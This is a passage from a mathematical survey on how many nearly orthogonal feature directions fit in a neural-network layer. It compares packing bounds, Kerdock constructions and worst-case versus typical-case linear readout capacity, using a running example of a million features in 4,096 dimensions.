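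Dropping the o(1) from the formula doesn't give a valid limit at d = 4,096. At μ = 0.1 the result is 2 × 10³¹ directions, far below the 3 × 10⁴⁴ that the finite bound supports.

### Alon's rank bound

Noga Alon's bound, from 2003, reaches a similar exponent by a shorter route. It concerns any symmetric m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most μ in size. As *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states it, the rank d of such a matrix satisfies

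d ≥ c log m/(μ² log(1/μ))

for some constant c. It applies when μ is at least 1/√m and below 1/2. Rearranged, it limits m to an exponential in dμ² log(1/μ).

The proof raises every entry to a power t, as the higher-order Welch bounds do, but lets t depend on m. If t is chosen so that μᵗ is about 1/√m, the off-diagonal entries have squares of at most about 1/m, and the squares of all the entries sum to at most about 2m. The trace is still m, so by the trace-and-rank argument the new matrix has rank at least about m²/(2m) = m/2. The rank also can't exceed C(d + t − 1, t), so m is at most about twice that binomial coefficient.

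The argument has poor constants, so at μ = 0.1 and d = 4,096 it allows more than 10²²⁰ directions. But it extends to the table of dot products between feature directions and separate readout directions, which is why Garg and colleagues could use it for sparse inputs.

### The improvements of August 2026

For 48 years, no one improved the exponent in Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's bound. In late 2025, *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) still described the newest progress on the bound as a constant-factor improvement. Then an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model proved a bound with a smaller exponent for every fixed μ between 0 and 1. This was one of ten results announced in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The tokens used to find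 all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices.

The older proofs attach one vector in a large auxiliary space to each point on the sphere. The new proof attaches a whole subspace, which moves with the point, and counts how many such subspaces can fit. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains that Alrabiah and Guruswami independently reached the same improvement for binary codes, using an argument from quantum information that involves closely related subspaces.

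The size of the new bound's improvement depends on μ. *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Laarhoven, 2026) applies the bound to algorithms that search for short vectors in lattices, where the relevant overlaps are 1/2 or more. At μ = 1/2, the exponent falls from 0.4009 to 0.3966 bits per dimension. Over 4,096 dimensions, that would lower the limit by a factor of more than 200,000.

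The gain almost disappears near orthogonality. Binary codes correspond to sign vectors, and a relative distance of 0.45 corresponds to an overlap of 0.1. At that distance, Barg's figures drop from 0.0252661 to 0.0252574 bits per coordinate, which lowers the count by about 2% over 4,096 coordinates.

Even that is optimistic for a layer of this size. The simplest spherical construction in OpenAI's manuscript of the same title builds its subspaces from polynomials whose degree is a fixed fraction of d. At μ = 0.1 the best fraction is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, or a degree of 0.02 in 4,096 dimensions. The degree must be a whole number, so this construction gives no improvement here.

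### Whether exponentially many directions fit

For d = 4,096, the constructions and limits compare as follows. The last column uses Levenshtein's bound.

| Overlap limit μ | Random, all at once | One at a time | Kerdock and Delsarte–Goethals codes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1 | 1 | 8,392,704 | 8,392,704 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
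| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10³⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹⁸ |

The random argument usually used to show that a layer has room for exponentially many features gives only 13 directions at μ = 0.05, fewer than the 4,096 coordinate axes, which don't overlap at all. It gives more directions than the axes only when μ reaches about 0.09. At μ = 0.2 it gives an enormous number, but with that much overlap, five active features can add up to an error as large as a sixth feature's full value.

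If the tolerance μ stays fixed as the dimension d grows, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Garg and colleagues' conclusion that neurons can store an exponential number of features has this form, because their construction keeps the number of active features and the error tolerance fixed. If μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, Levenshtein's bound shows that the count grows no faster than a fixed power of d. At exactly μ = 1/√d, the count is d(d + 2)/2 when d is a power of four, which is quadratic growth.

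So "exponentially many" is a poor guide to how many directions fit in a single layer. With d = 4,096, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the random count by about 2,000, and knowing that the growth is exponential doesn't determine which μ a network can tolerate.

### What numerical optimisation finds

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured how tightly an ordinary optimiser can pack directions. Each run started from m random unit vectors in d dimensions. The optimiser then spent 5,000 steps reducing the sum of |aᵢ · aⱼ|ᵖ over all pairs, with p between 40 and 60. At these high powers, the largest overlaps dominate the sum, so the optimiser mainly reduces those. Guha tried 13 values of d from 32 to 4,096 and values of m from 2,000 to 32,000, but used m above 8,000 only when d was at least 1,536.

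A formula of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss kind, with ln m in it, fitted the results badly even after Guha refitted its constant. The average error was about 975%. Replacing ln m with ln(m/d) reduced this to 7.9%:

μ = √(C ln(m/d)/d), with C ≈ 1.29

The change makes sense near m = d, where the overlap should fall to zero because orthogonal directions are available. For purely random vectors, Guha kept the best of 1,000 draws at each size, and the older form √(C ln m/d) fitted well with C ≈ 3.03.

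Guha then puts overlap limits estimated from language-model embeddings into the fitted formula and calls the result an upper bound on capacity. The experiment can't establish an upper bound, because finding m directions with overlaps below μ only shows that at least m fit. A better arrangement is known in 4,096 dimensions. For m = 32,000, at the edge of the tested range, the formula gives an overlap of 0.025, while any 32,000 of the Kerdock directions have overlaps of at most 1/64, or about 0.0156. At μ = 1/64, the formula predicts about 8,900 directions, roughly a thousandth of the true number.

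The formula is more useful as a description of what gradient descent achieves when its only task is to spread directions apart. For the running example, it gives μ ≈ 0.042, half the value guaranteed by adding vectors one at a time. This is an extrapolation, because the data at d = 4,096 stop at 7.8 directions per dimension and the example has 244. Guha tested ratios that high, but only in the smallest space, with 8,000 vectors in 32 dimensions.

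Such constants drift. Extended to a million directions, the fit for random vectors predicts a largest overlap of 0.101 instead of about 0.11. Capacity depends exponentially on μ²/C, so a modest error in C produces a very large error in m. The formula also doesn't describe a trained network whose loss rewards something other than low overlap, and it is meaningless below m = d.

### Features that occupy several dimensions

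Some features need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in a plane. The natural measure of overlap between two such features is the largest dot product between a unit vector in one feature's subspace and a unit vector in the other's.

Near-orthogonal directions can be combined to represent features with more than one dimension. Suppose each feature has q dimensions and is assigned its own q mutually orthogonal directions from a set in which no two directions overlap by more than μ. A unit vector in the subspace they span has coefficients whose squares add up to 1 and whose absolute values therefore add up to at most √q. The dot product of two unit vectors from different subspaces is then at most μ × √q × √q = qμ. If the directions within a subspace are only nearly orthogonal, the limit becomes qμ/(1 − qμ), provided qμ is below 1.

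To keep the overlap between q-dimensional subspaces below δ, the building blocks need overlaps of about δ/q. The random construction gives on the order of (1/q) exp(c dδ²/q²) subspaces, for a constant c. This is still exponential in d, but the exponent for planes (q = 2) is a quarter of the exponent for single directions.

Much of that loss comes from the grouping. Drawing whole subspaces at random, and checking a fine grid of unit vectors in each, gives at least 9^(−q) exp(dδ²/16) subspaces. The dimension q now reduces the count only through the factor 9^(−q), not through the exponent dδ²/16, so the bound is far better when q is large.

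The upper limits on the number of directions also apply to subspaces. Picking one direction from each subspace produces a set of directions with overlaps of at most δ, so the number of subspaces can't exceed the maximum number of directions for the same δ.

For planes in the 4,096-dimensional layer, the Kerdock directions again do much better than chance. Pairing them within each orthonormal basis gives 4,196,352 planes, no two of which overlap by more than 2/64, or about 0.031. A million two-dimensional features would therefore fit with only twice the overlap of a million one-dimensional ones.

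## Reading features with dot products when any combination may occur

Small overlaps between pairs of directions help a network only if later neurons can read feature values from a sum of several directions. The strictest version of this requirement is linear accessibility on every k-sparse input, which means that each readout's error must stay below ε whichever k features are active and whatever values between −1 and 1 they take.

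### How small overlaps add up

With unit-length feature directions and a tied readout, the reading for an inactive feature i is the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ) over the k active features. Each term is at most μ in size, so the error is at most kμ. The error reaches kμ when every active feature overlaps feature i by μ in size and has whichever value, 1 or −1, makes its term positive. At μ = 0.05, ten active features can raise the reading for an inactive feature to 1/2.

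If feature values can't be negative, the k overlaps must have the same sign. This makes little difference, because any 2k overlaps include at least k with the same sign.

To guarantee an error below ε, it is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. Random directions can all have overlaps below μ when m ≤ exp(dμ²/4). Substituting ε/k for μ and solving for d gives a sufficient width:

d ≥ 4k² ln m/ε²

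Garg and colleagues state this upper bound as d = O(k² log m/ε²), so the exponent in the number of features is proportional to 1/k². In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 1/2, the formula allows exp(256/k²) features. That is 8.9 million when four may be active at once, 28,000 when five may be, and 55 when eight may be. With the running example's million features, the guarantee therefore covers up to four active at once.

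The kμ bound is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that a single feature has k overlaps as large as the worst pair in the whole set. With values between −1 and 1, the exact worst-case error for an inactive feature is the sum of its k largest absolute overlaps. Joel Tropp named the maximum of this sum over all features the Babel function.

For random sign vectors, we can bound these sums directly. The chance that k given overlaps, with given signs, add up to ε or more is at most exp(−dε²/(2k)). There are m choices for the feature being read, C(m − 1, k) choices for the active features and 2ᵏ choices for their signs. If the product of these three counts and the probability bound is below 1, some set of directions meets the tolerance. In the running example, this allows five active features instead of four.

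The growth with k² remains because two effects multiply. With more active features, large sums become more likely, so the exponent in the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The number of combinations for which the readout must work also grows, roughly as mᵏ.

### Why quadratic growth is unavoidable

The Welch bound keeps μ near or above 1/√d when features far outnumber dimensions, so the condition kμ ≤ ε can hold only if d is at least about k²/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that this limits only what can be proved with the kμ argument. Linear readouts whose directions differ from the feature directions might need fewer dimensions.

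The conclusion extends to all linear readouts. The dot products rᵢ · aⱼ form an m × m matrix C, which still has rank at most d after each row is divided by its diagonal entry. The version of the Welch bound that Borobia and colleagues proved for separate readout directions therefore applies, so some row must have off-diagonal entries whose squares add up to at least (m − d)/d.

Let S be the sum of the k largest absolute off-diagonal entries in that row. The k-th largest is at most S/k, and so are all the smaller ones. The squares in the row therefore add up to at most S² + m(S/k)², which gives

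(m − d)/d ≤ S²(1 + m/k²)

If m is at least 2d and k is at most √m, this simplifies to d ≥ k²/(4S²). For the readout to meet the tolerance, the k largest entries must add up to less than ε before they are divided by the diagonal entry, which must exceed 1 − ε. So S is below ε/(1 − ε), and for any fixed ε below 1, d must grow at least as fast as k².

This argument gives a lower limit on d that does not depend on the number of features, m, whereas the sufficient width grows with ln m.

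### The lower bound of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng

Garg and colleagues proved that the necessary width also grows with m. For a fixed tolerance, any linear readout that works on every k-sparse input needs

d = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k))

which means that d is at least a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The constant depends on ε. The theorem assumes that ε > √5 k^(3/2)/√m, and it allows feature and readout directions of any length.

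The proof uses the same table C, without dividing its rows. Activating only feature i, with value 1, shows that its diagonal entry exceeds 1 − ε. Activating k other features with value 1 shows that the sum of any k off-diagonal entries in a row has absolute value below ε. A row therefore can't contain 2k off-diagonal entries with absolute value above ε/k, because at least k of them would share a sign, and the absolute value of their sum would exceed ε. The aim is to show that a layer with too few dimensions must have such a row.

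The first step is to show, using Alon's rank bound, that C has large off-diagonal entries when d is too small. For any n of the m features, their rows and columns form an n × n submatrix of C. If all its off-diagonal entries were at most ε/k in size, dividing each row by its diagonal entry would leave ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most x = ε/((1 − ε)k) elsewhere. By Alon's bound, the submatrix's rank would then be at least a constant times log n/(x² log(1/x)), which for fixed ε grows as (k²/log k) log n. The rank can't exceed d, so if d is smaller than this bound, every group of n features must include a pair whose entry is larger than ε/k in size.

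The proof uses the fact that every group of n features contains an interfering pair, because one large entry isn't enough to exceed the tolerance, and applying Alon's bound only once, to the whole table, would lose the dependence on k.

We can draw a graph with one node per feature, joining two features if either interferes with the other's readout by more than ε/k. Any n nodes include at least one joined pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of edges such a graph can have, which is reached by splitting the features into n − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joining every pair within a group. Garg and colleagues set n = m/(4k + 1), so each group has about 4k + 1 members and each feature has about 4k neighbours.

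An edge guarantees a large entry in only one of the two features' rows. The rows therefore average at least 2k large entries, so some row has at least 2k. At least k of those entries have the same sign, so activating the corresponding k features pushes the reading past the tolerance. This is a contradiction, so d can't be below the bound. The proof uses only inputs with values 0 and 1, so the bound still holds when negative values are forbidden.

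The sufficient and necessary widths differ by a factor of about log k when m is much larger than k. The Kerdock directions show that the lower bound grows at the right rate in at least one range. When d is a power of four, they provide d(d + 2)/2 directions with overlaps of at most 1/√d, so a width of about k²/ε² is enough, without the factor ln m. With m near d²/2 and k near ε√d, log(m/k) is about three times log k, so the lower bound also grows as k².

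*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* treats the k² growth as a geometric limit on suppressing interference across all combinations at once.

In that 2026 paper, decoding only has to succeed with high probability, which requires far less width. Nonlinear decoders can also work with less width, even when they must handle every combination of features.

### Feature directions that are nearly parallel

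The tolerance limits the dot products rᵢ · aⱼ between one feature's readout direction and another's feature direction. It does not directly limit aᵢ · aⱼ, the dot product of the two feature directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy" in a plane. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "happy", so their dot product is 0.8. The readout directions (1, −4/3) for "cat" and (0, 5/3) for "happy" still recover both values perfectly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

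The same separation is possible with far more features than dimensions. Take near-orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and set aside two further dimensions, with unit vectors u and v along them. Then define

aᵢ = cᵢ + λu and rᵢ = cᵢ + λv

Since u and v are orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ, the dot product rᵢ · aⱼ equals cᵢ · cⱼ, so the readout is exactly as accurate as a tied readout of the original vectors. But all the feature directions now share a large component along u. With λ = 3, the cosine between any two feature directions is about 0.9, while the cosine between a feature direction and its own readout direction is 0.1. Increasing λ brings the first cosine as close to 1 and the second as close to 0 as we like.

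In Garg and colleagues' construction, u and v are only nearly orthogonal to the other vectors, which multiplies the required width by a constant that depends on λ. Either way, high cosine similarity between feature directions doesn't show that a linear readout will fail. The lower-bound proof had to work with the table C because finding two overlapping feature directions would have proved nothing about an untied readout.

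These arrangements need long vectors. With λ = 3, every feature and readout direction has length √10. If no vector may be longer than γ, the requirement rᵢ · aᵢ > 1 − ε means the cosine between rᵢ and aᵢ must exceed (1 − ε)/γ². For lengths of at most 1 and a small tolerance, each readout direction must nearly coincide with its feature direction, and different feature directions must be nearly orthogonal. At ε = 0.01, the cosine between a feature direction and its readout direction is at least 0.99, and the cosine between two feature directions is at most about 0.15. At ε = 1/2, Garg and colleagues' limit on the cosine between two feature directions exceeds 1, so it doesn't restrict the angle between them.

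### Binary features, biases and activation functions

Many features are either present or absent, and a neuron reading one can add a bias and apply an activation function. It may be enough for the neuron's output to be positive exactly when the feature is present, even if it doesn't accurately estimate the feature's value. Garg and colleagues proved that this easier task has a lower bound of the same form, d = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)), for k < √m.

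An increasing activation function can't change the order of its inputs. If the neuron's output separates the two cases, then rᵢ · h must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A threshold on rᵢ · h can therefore separate the two cases too, so the nonlinearity adds nothing.

To bound the width, we scale each readout direction so that rᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The reading for feature i is then 0 when no features are active and 1 when only feature i is active, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 1. If the layer is too narrow, Alon's bound and Turán's theorem again imply that some feature i has 2k off-diagonal entries, this time larger than 1/(k − 1) in size. If k of these entries are positive, activating the corresponding k features gives a reading above 1 although feature i is absent. If k are negative, activating feature i with k − 1 of the corresponding features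 gives a reading below 0 although feature i is present. In either case, any threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies feature i.

The published proof uses a cutoff of 1/k and shows only the positive case. The slightly larger cutoff covers both cases and changes only the constant. The proof's group size also requires k²(4k + 1) < m, which is stricter than k < √m. The Welch argument covers larger k by giving d ≥ (k − 1)²/3, which has the same order of growth in that range.

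The lower bound concerns the worst combination of k active features, so it is consistent with the toy autoencoder result, where the ReLU helped on inputs with only one active feature.

### Two accounts of the lower bound's conditions

Shi and colleagues describe the scope of the lower bound more narrowly than Garg and colleagues do. They say it applies when ε is below 1/2, k is at least 2 and grows no faster than log m, and m is sufficiently large. They also say it doesn't apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation.

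Garg and colleagues' wider range for k is correct. They mention k = O(log m) only in a remark about which values interest them, and their proof doesn't use it. For m = 1,000,000 and ε = 1/2, their condition ε > √5 k^(3/2)/√m allows k up to 36, while ln m is about 14. For k between that limit and √m, the Welch argument again gives growth of the same order.

Shi and colleagues supply two conditions that the theorem's statement lacks. At k = 1, log k is zero and the formula has no meaning. If ε is above 1, a readout that always returns zero meets the tolerance in a layer of any width, so no such lower bound can hold. Garg and colleagues need ε < k/(k + 2) to use Alon's bound. That threshold is 1/2 at k = 2 and rises towards 1 as k grows, so an upper limit of 1/2 on ε meets this requirement for every k from 2 upwards.

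Excluding all nonlinear decoders is too broad, because the result for binary features also covers decoders that add a bias and then apply any increasing activation function. The exclusion is correct for decoders that compute in several steps.

### Exact thresholds for a given set of directions

The constants in these bounds are unknown or loose, so the bounds don't determine how many active features a given set of directions can handle. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact criterion for the case with binary features and a tied readout, followed by a bias and a ReLU. The output must be positive for active features and zero for all others.

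With unit-length directions, the highest reading for an absent feature is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. The lowest reading for a present feature is 1 minus the sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, taken as positive numbers. A suitable bias exists if and only if the first reading is below the second. In other words, for every feature,

(sum of k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in size) < 1

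Checking this requires only sorting each feature's overlaps. A simpler estimate ignores their signs and uses k′, the largest k for which every feature's k − 1 largest absolute overlaps sum to less than 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the true threshold lies between k′/2, rounded down, and k′. Three directions at 120 degrees reach the upper end, with a threshold of k′ = 2, because they have no positive overlaps to cause false alarms.

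Equiangular tight frames with m > d + 1 are always at the lower end. Since μ equals the Welch bound,

k = ⌊k′/2⌋, where k′ = ⌈√(d(m − 1)/(m − d))⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The hard part of the proof is to show that some feature has enough overlaps of both signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that at most one direction in such a frame can have strongly unbalanced signs. An input can therefore use k positive overlaps to create a false alarm, and another can use k − 1 negative ones to hide a feature.

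For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the square root is exactly 7, so k′ = 7, k = 3 and every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, the dot product is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold of 4/7 separates them. With four active features, the dot product can be 4/7 for an absent feature and 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 for a present one, so no threshold always separates them.

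Ivanitskiy and colleagues also plot a favourable combination of six active features from a frame of this size, which a threshold of 6/7 correctly identifies. With other combinations of six, the dot product could be as high as 6/7 for an absent feature and as low as 2/7 for a present one.

For random directions with independent Gaussian coordinates, they proved that with probability at least 90%, k′ is at least

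⌊½√(d/ln(40m²))⌋

and at most ⌈(3/2)√(5d)⌉, provided m ≥ d ≥ 100. In the running example the lower limit is 5, which guarantees a threshold of only 2. That is weaker than the five active features obtained above for random sign vectors. The theorem is more useful for its growth rate. The guaranteed k grows as √(d/log m) for random directions, and equiangular frames remove the logarithm.

These thresholds apply to tied readouts. Borobia and colleagues calculate the corresponding limit for the best linear readout of a given set of directions, again with binary features and a threshold. Every such readout of feature i fails if a weighted average of activation vectors that contain the feature equals a weighted average of vectors that don't, because a linear reading of an average is the average of the readings. Finding the smallest k at which this happens takes one linear programme per feature.

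In sets with twice as many features as dimensions, the measured limit for the worst feature rose from 3.2 at d = 50 to 8.9 at d = 400 when directions were random. It grew as d to the power 0.498, close to the 0.5 expected if width is proportional to k². Small networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their error had higher limits, 4.5 and 10.5 at the same widths, but their advantage over random directions had begun to shrink by d = 400. Networks trained on squared error had limits close to 1, meaning that at least one feature became unreadable once a second feature could be active.

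Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. They used a condition that guarantees a set has at least one feature that no linear readout with a threshold can recover on every input. Every set met this condition once 13 to 45 features could be active together, depending on the set. Random sets with the same number of directions and dimensions met it only when 4 to 40 more features could be active. These figures describe the worst feature on the worst inputs, and don't measure how often a readout fails in use.

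### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

For the running example with ε = 1/2, an equiangular tight frame would have μ ≈ 1/64.13. The formula then gives k′ = 65 and k = 32. The kμ bound also gives k = 32, since 32/64.13 is just under 1/2. No equiangular tight frame of this size exists, but a million of the Kerdock directions give the same result.

Their overlaps are at most 1/64, so with 32 active features a tied readout can have an error of exactly 1/2, but the tolerance requires an error below 1/2. Setting each readout direction to 0.98 times the feature direction fixes this. The error for an absent feature is then at most 0.98 × 32/64 = 0.49. For a present feature, the readout loses up to 0.02 of the value and at most 31 other features interfere, so the error is at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 31/64 ≈ 0.495.

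No linear readout can handle 33 active features. For each feature, the k largest interfering entries must add up to less than 1/2. The k − 1 largest, plus any error in the feature's own strength, must also add up to less than 1/2. Together, these conditions give (2k − 1)t < 1, where t is the k-th largest entry relative to the diagonal one. By the Welch argument, some feature has squared relative entries that add up to at least 243.14. Its k − 1 largest entries contribute less than 1/4 to that total. The remaining entries, fewer than a million, must make up the rest, so t is at least 0.01558. Then 2k − 1 is below 64.2, so k is at most 32.

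| Directions | Readout | Active features covered at ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using the largest overlap | Tied | 4 |
| Random, using sums of overlaps | Tied | 5 |
| Equiangular tight frame, if one existed | Tied | 32 |
| A million Kerdock directions | Tied, shortened by 2% | 32 |
| Any | Any linear readout | At most 32 |

The gap between 5 and 32 comes from the few large overlaps among random directions, because a worst-case input activates exactly those features.

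## Reading features with dot products on typical inputs

In the running example, the worst-case guarantee for random directions covers four active features, or five by a sharper calculation. It is this low because it has to hold even for inputs that activate exactly the features whose directions overlap most with the one being read, and few inputs do this. If the choice of active features is unrelated to how the directions overlap, some overlaps raise a reading and others lower it, so much of the interference cancels. The width a linear readout needs then grows in proportion to k, rather than k² as in the worst case.

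### Why interference partly cancels

Suppose we draw unit-length feature directions independently and uniformly from the sphere and use a tied readout. The interference in feature i is the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features. Each overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. Its average square is 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and every coordinate has the same distribution. For different j the overlaps are independent, so when we square the sum and average, the cross terms vanish:

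average of (interference)² = (1/d) Σ zⱼ² ≤ k/d

The interference therefore has a typical size of at most √(k/d). If k overlaps of size 1/√d all had the same sign, they would add up to a total of size k/√d, which is √k times as large. With 25 active features of value 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 0.08, and the total would be 0.39 if all the overlaps had the same sign. The interference still partly cancels when all the feature values are positive, because the overlaps have mixed signs.

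### From one reading to a million

A layer with a million features has a million readings, and the largest errors among them are several times the typical size. Enrico Vompa bounds them in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* with the same exponential argument that limits the overlap of two random sign vectors. For uniformly random directions, the average of exp(λ aᵢ · aⱼ) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)). Multiplying these averages over the k active features and choosing the best λ gives

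P(|interference in feature i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

The chance that at least one of the m readings is off by ε or more is at most m times this. To keep it below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

We have to fix the set of active features before drawing the directions. The feature values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions.

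The second factor of k in the worst-case width came from covering all of the roughly mᵏ possible active sets, which isn't necessary for typical inputs.

The bound assumes that the activations contain only the features. If other noise uses a fraction α of the tolerance, the interference must stay below (1 − α)ε, and the required width grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)².

Vompa tested the theory by simulation, with 2 to 24 active features of value 1, 512 to 4,096 total features, 64 to 512 dimensions, and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. He ran 40,000 trials for each combination and compared the observed failure rate with a prediction that treats the interference as Gaussian with variance k/d. He kept only combinations with at least 100 failures, so the lowest rate he could measure was 0.25%. The prediction converged on the observed rate as failures became rarer. This held for directions built from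 random signs, and results were similar for Gaussian and Laplace coordinates. The simulations confirm the calculation for random directions, but they don't test whether a trained network's directions behave like random ones.

### Fixed directions and random active sets

A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so it is more natural to put the randomness in the inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do this for binary features, each independently active with probability p, so the expected number of active features is k = pm. They use the same decoder (a tied readout with a bias and a ReLU) and the same test of success as in their worst-case criterion.

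The bias for feature i has two parts. One places the threshold halfway between absent and present. The other subtracts the average interference, p Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ). What remains is the deviation from that average,

Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)(xⱼ − p), summed over j ≠ i

where xⱼ is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Each term has mean zero and variance p(1 − p)(aᵢ · aⱼ)². Because the features are active independently, the variances add up, and the total is at most p Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)². In a tight frame, the squares of any unit vector's dot products with the m directions sum to m/d. The variance of the interference is therefore at most

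p × m/d = k/d

which is the same figure as for random directions, although nothing about the directions is random here. An unusually large overlap with one feature doesn't affect this step, since only the sum of squares matters.

Large overlaps matter when we bound the chance of a rare, large error. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance and the largest possible single term, bounds the chance of a deviation of 1/2 or more by 2 exp(−(1/8)/(k/d + μ/6)). Adding this up over all m features shows that the decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

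k ≤ d × (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

If the coherence μ is much smaller than 1/log m, the layer tolerates an expected activity up to order d/log m.

In the running example, μ is too large for the second term to be negligible. Taking 244 of the Kerdock bases gives a tight frame of 999,424 directions with μ = 1/64. For δ = 0.01, the formula covers an average of 16 active features, but the worst-case argument already covers 32 for these directions. The theorem is therefore useful here for its rate of growth rather than for the number of active features it gives.

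### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 1/2 leaves the same margin against false alarms as against misses, but false alarms have far more chances to occur. If 30 out of a million features are active, 999,970 absent features could each read too high, while only 30 present ones could read too low. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how much this saves. They used directions with independent Gaussian coordinates and exactly k active binary features, chosen at random. Given the activation vector h, the readings of absent features are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation close to √(k/d). The largest of m − k such variables is about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations above zero. By the same reasoning, the lowest reading of a present feature is about √(2 ln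 k) standard deviations below 1.

With a threshold of 1/2, the first of these distances must be less than 1/2, which requires

d ≈ 8k ln(m − k)

With the best threshold, the two distances only have to add up to less than 1, so the requirement is

d ≈ 2k(√ln k + √ln(m − k))²

Both formulas are sharp in the limit of large k and m/k. The chance that every reading falls on the correct side of the threshold tends to 1 if the width is a fixed percentage above the formula, and to 0 if it is a fixed percentage below. When ln k is much smaller than ln m, the best threshold needs only 2k ln m dimensions, a quarter of the 8k ln m that the midpoint needs. When ln k is close to ln m, both formulas approach 8k ln k, so moving the threshold gains nothing. Vompa's bound with ε = 1/2 is 8k ln(2m/δ), so its leading constant is the best possible for a midpoint threshold.

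The running example falls between these extremes. With Gaussian readings and at most a 1% chance of any mistake, a threshold of 1/2 works for up to about 32 active binary features. Raising the threshold to about 0.61 increases this to about 45.

### An estimate that mixed the two cases

An informal estimate posted on an AI alignment forum in 2024 derived its logarithmic factor incorrectly. It used √(8 ln m/d), a bound on the worst pair derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as the typical noise from one active feature. It then added the noise from k features like the steps of a random walk, which multiplies it by √k, and required the total to be below 1. This gave k < d/(8 ln m).

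A commenter objected that two random unit vectors typically overlap by 1/√d, so the limit on the number of active features should be k < d, without the logarithm. The post's author acknowledged having treated the worst case as typical. Another reader had noticed that, for 100 features in 100 dimensions, the original formula allows fewer than three to be active at once, although all 100 could be active if their directions were orthogonal.

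The commenter was right about the typical overlap, but k < d isn't a usable capacity either. With 4,096 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 1, and a threshold of 1/2 would give false positives for about 300,000 of the million features. The capacity formula does need a logarithm, because all m readings have to be correct. The original formula matches the midpoint requirement of 8k ln m only by coincidence, because the lemma's constant of 8 is four times too large and using a tolerance of 1 instead of 1/2 cancels the excess.

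### What the figures for the running example promise

For d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's bound gives k ≤ 26.8, so it covers up to 26 active features. All the readouts in this table are tied.

| Directions | Inputs | Requirement | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, using the largest overlap | Every combination | All errors below 1/2 | 4 |
| A million Kerdock directions, readout shortened by 2% | Every combination | All errors below 1/2 | 32 |
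| Random | Active set chosen independently of the directions | All errors below 1/2, with 99% probability | 26 |
| Random | Random active set, binary values | All features on the correct side of 1/2, with 99% probability | About 32 |
| Random | Random active set, binary values | All features on the correct side of 0.61, with 99% probability | About 45 |

The figure of 4 means that some set of a million directions works for every choice of four active features and all their possible values. The figure of 26 means that if we choose 26 features first and then draw the directions, there is at most a 1% chance that any of the million readings is off by 1/2 or more. There are about 10¹²⁹ sets of 26 features, so a 1% failure rate would still leave about 10¹²⁷ sets on which the readout fails.

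The guarantee is weaker for one fixed draw of directions. The share of active sets that fail is at most 1% on average over draws, so at least 90% of draws fail on no more than 10% of the sets. Reducing the failure probability δ from 1% to one in a million lowers the number of active features only from 26 to 18, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

The rise from 4 to 26 also depends on the directions being random. Carefully arranged Kerdock directions can handle 32 active features in every combination, which is more than the typical-case bound covers for random directions. In a wider layer, with 16,384 dimensions, the typical-case bound is higher, at 107 features compared with the Kerdock guarantee of 64.

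### When interference doesn't cancel

Vompa's theorem allows any correlation among the values of active features, but its conclusion fails when the features' directions depend on which features occur together, as they may after training. In 4,096 dimensions, ten unrelated active features typically shift a feature's reading by 0.05, while ten related ones that each overlap with that feature by 0.1 shift the reading by 1.

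That shift may be useful. Prieto and colleagues show that if the feature values vary along no more than d independent combinations, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly, and the interference in each feature is then proportional to the feature's own value. They also explain why training that penalises large weights could lead to this arrangement. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires feature directions of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to about m, while using the correlations requires a total of only d.

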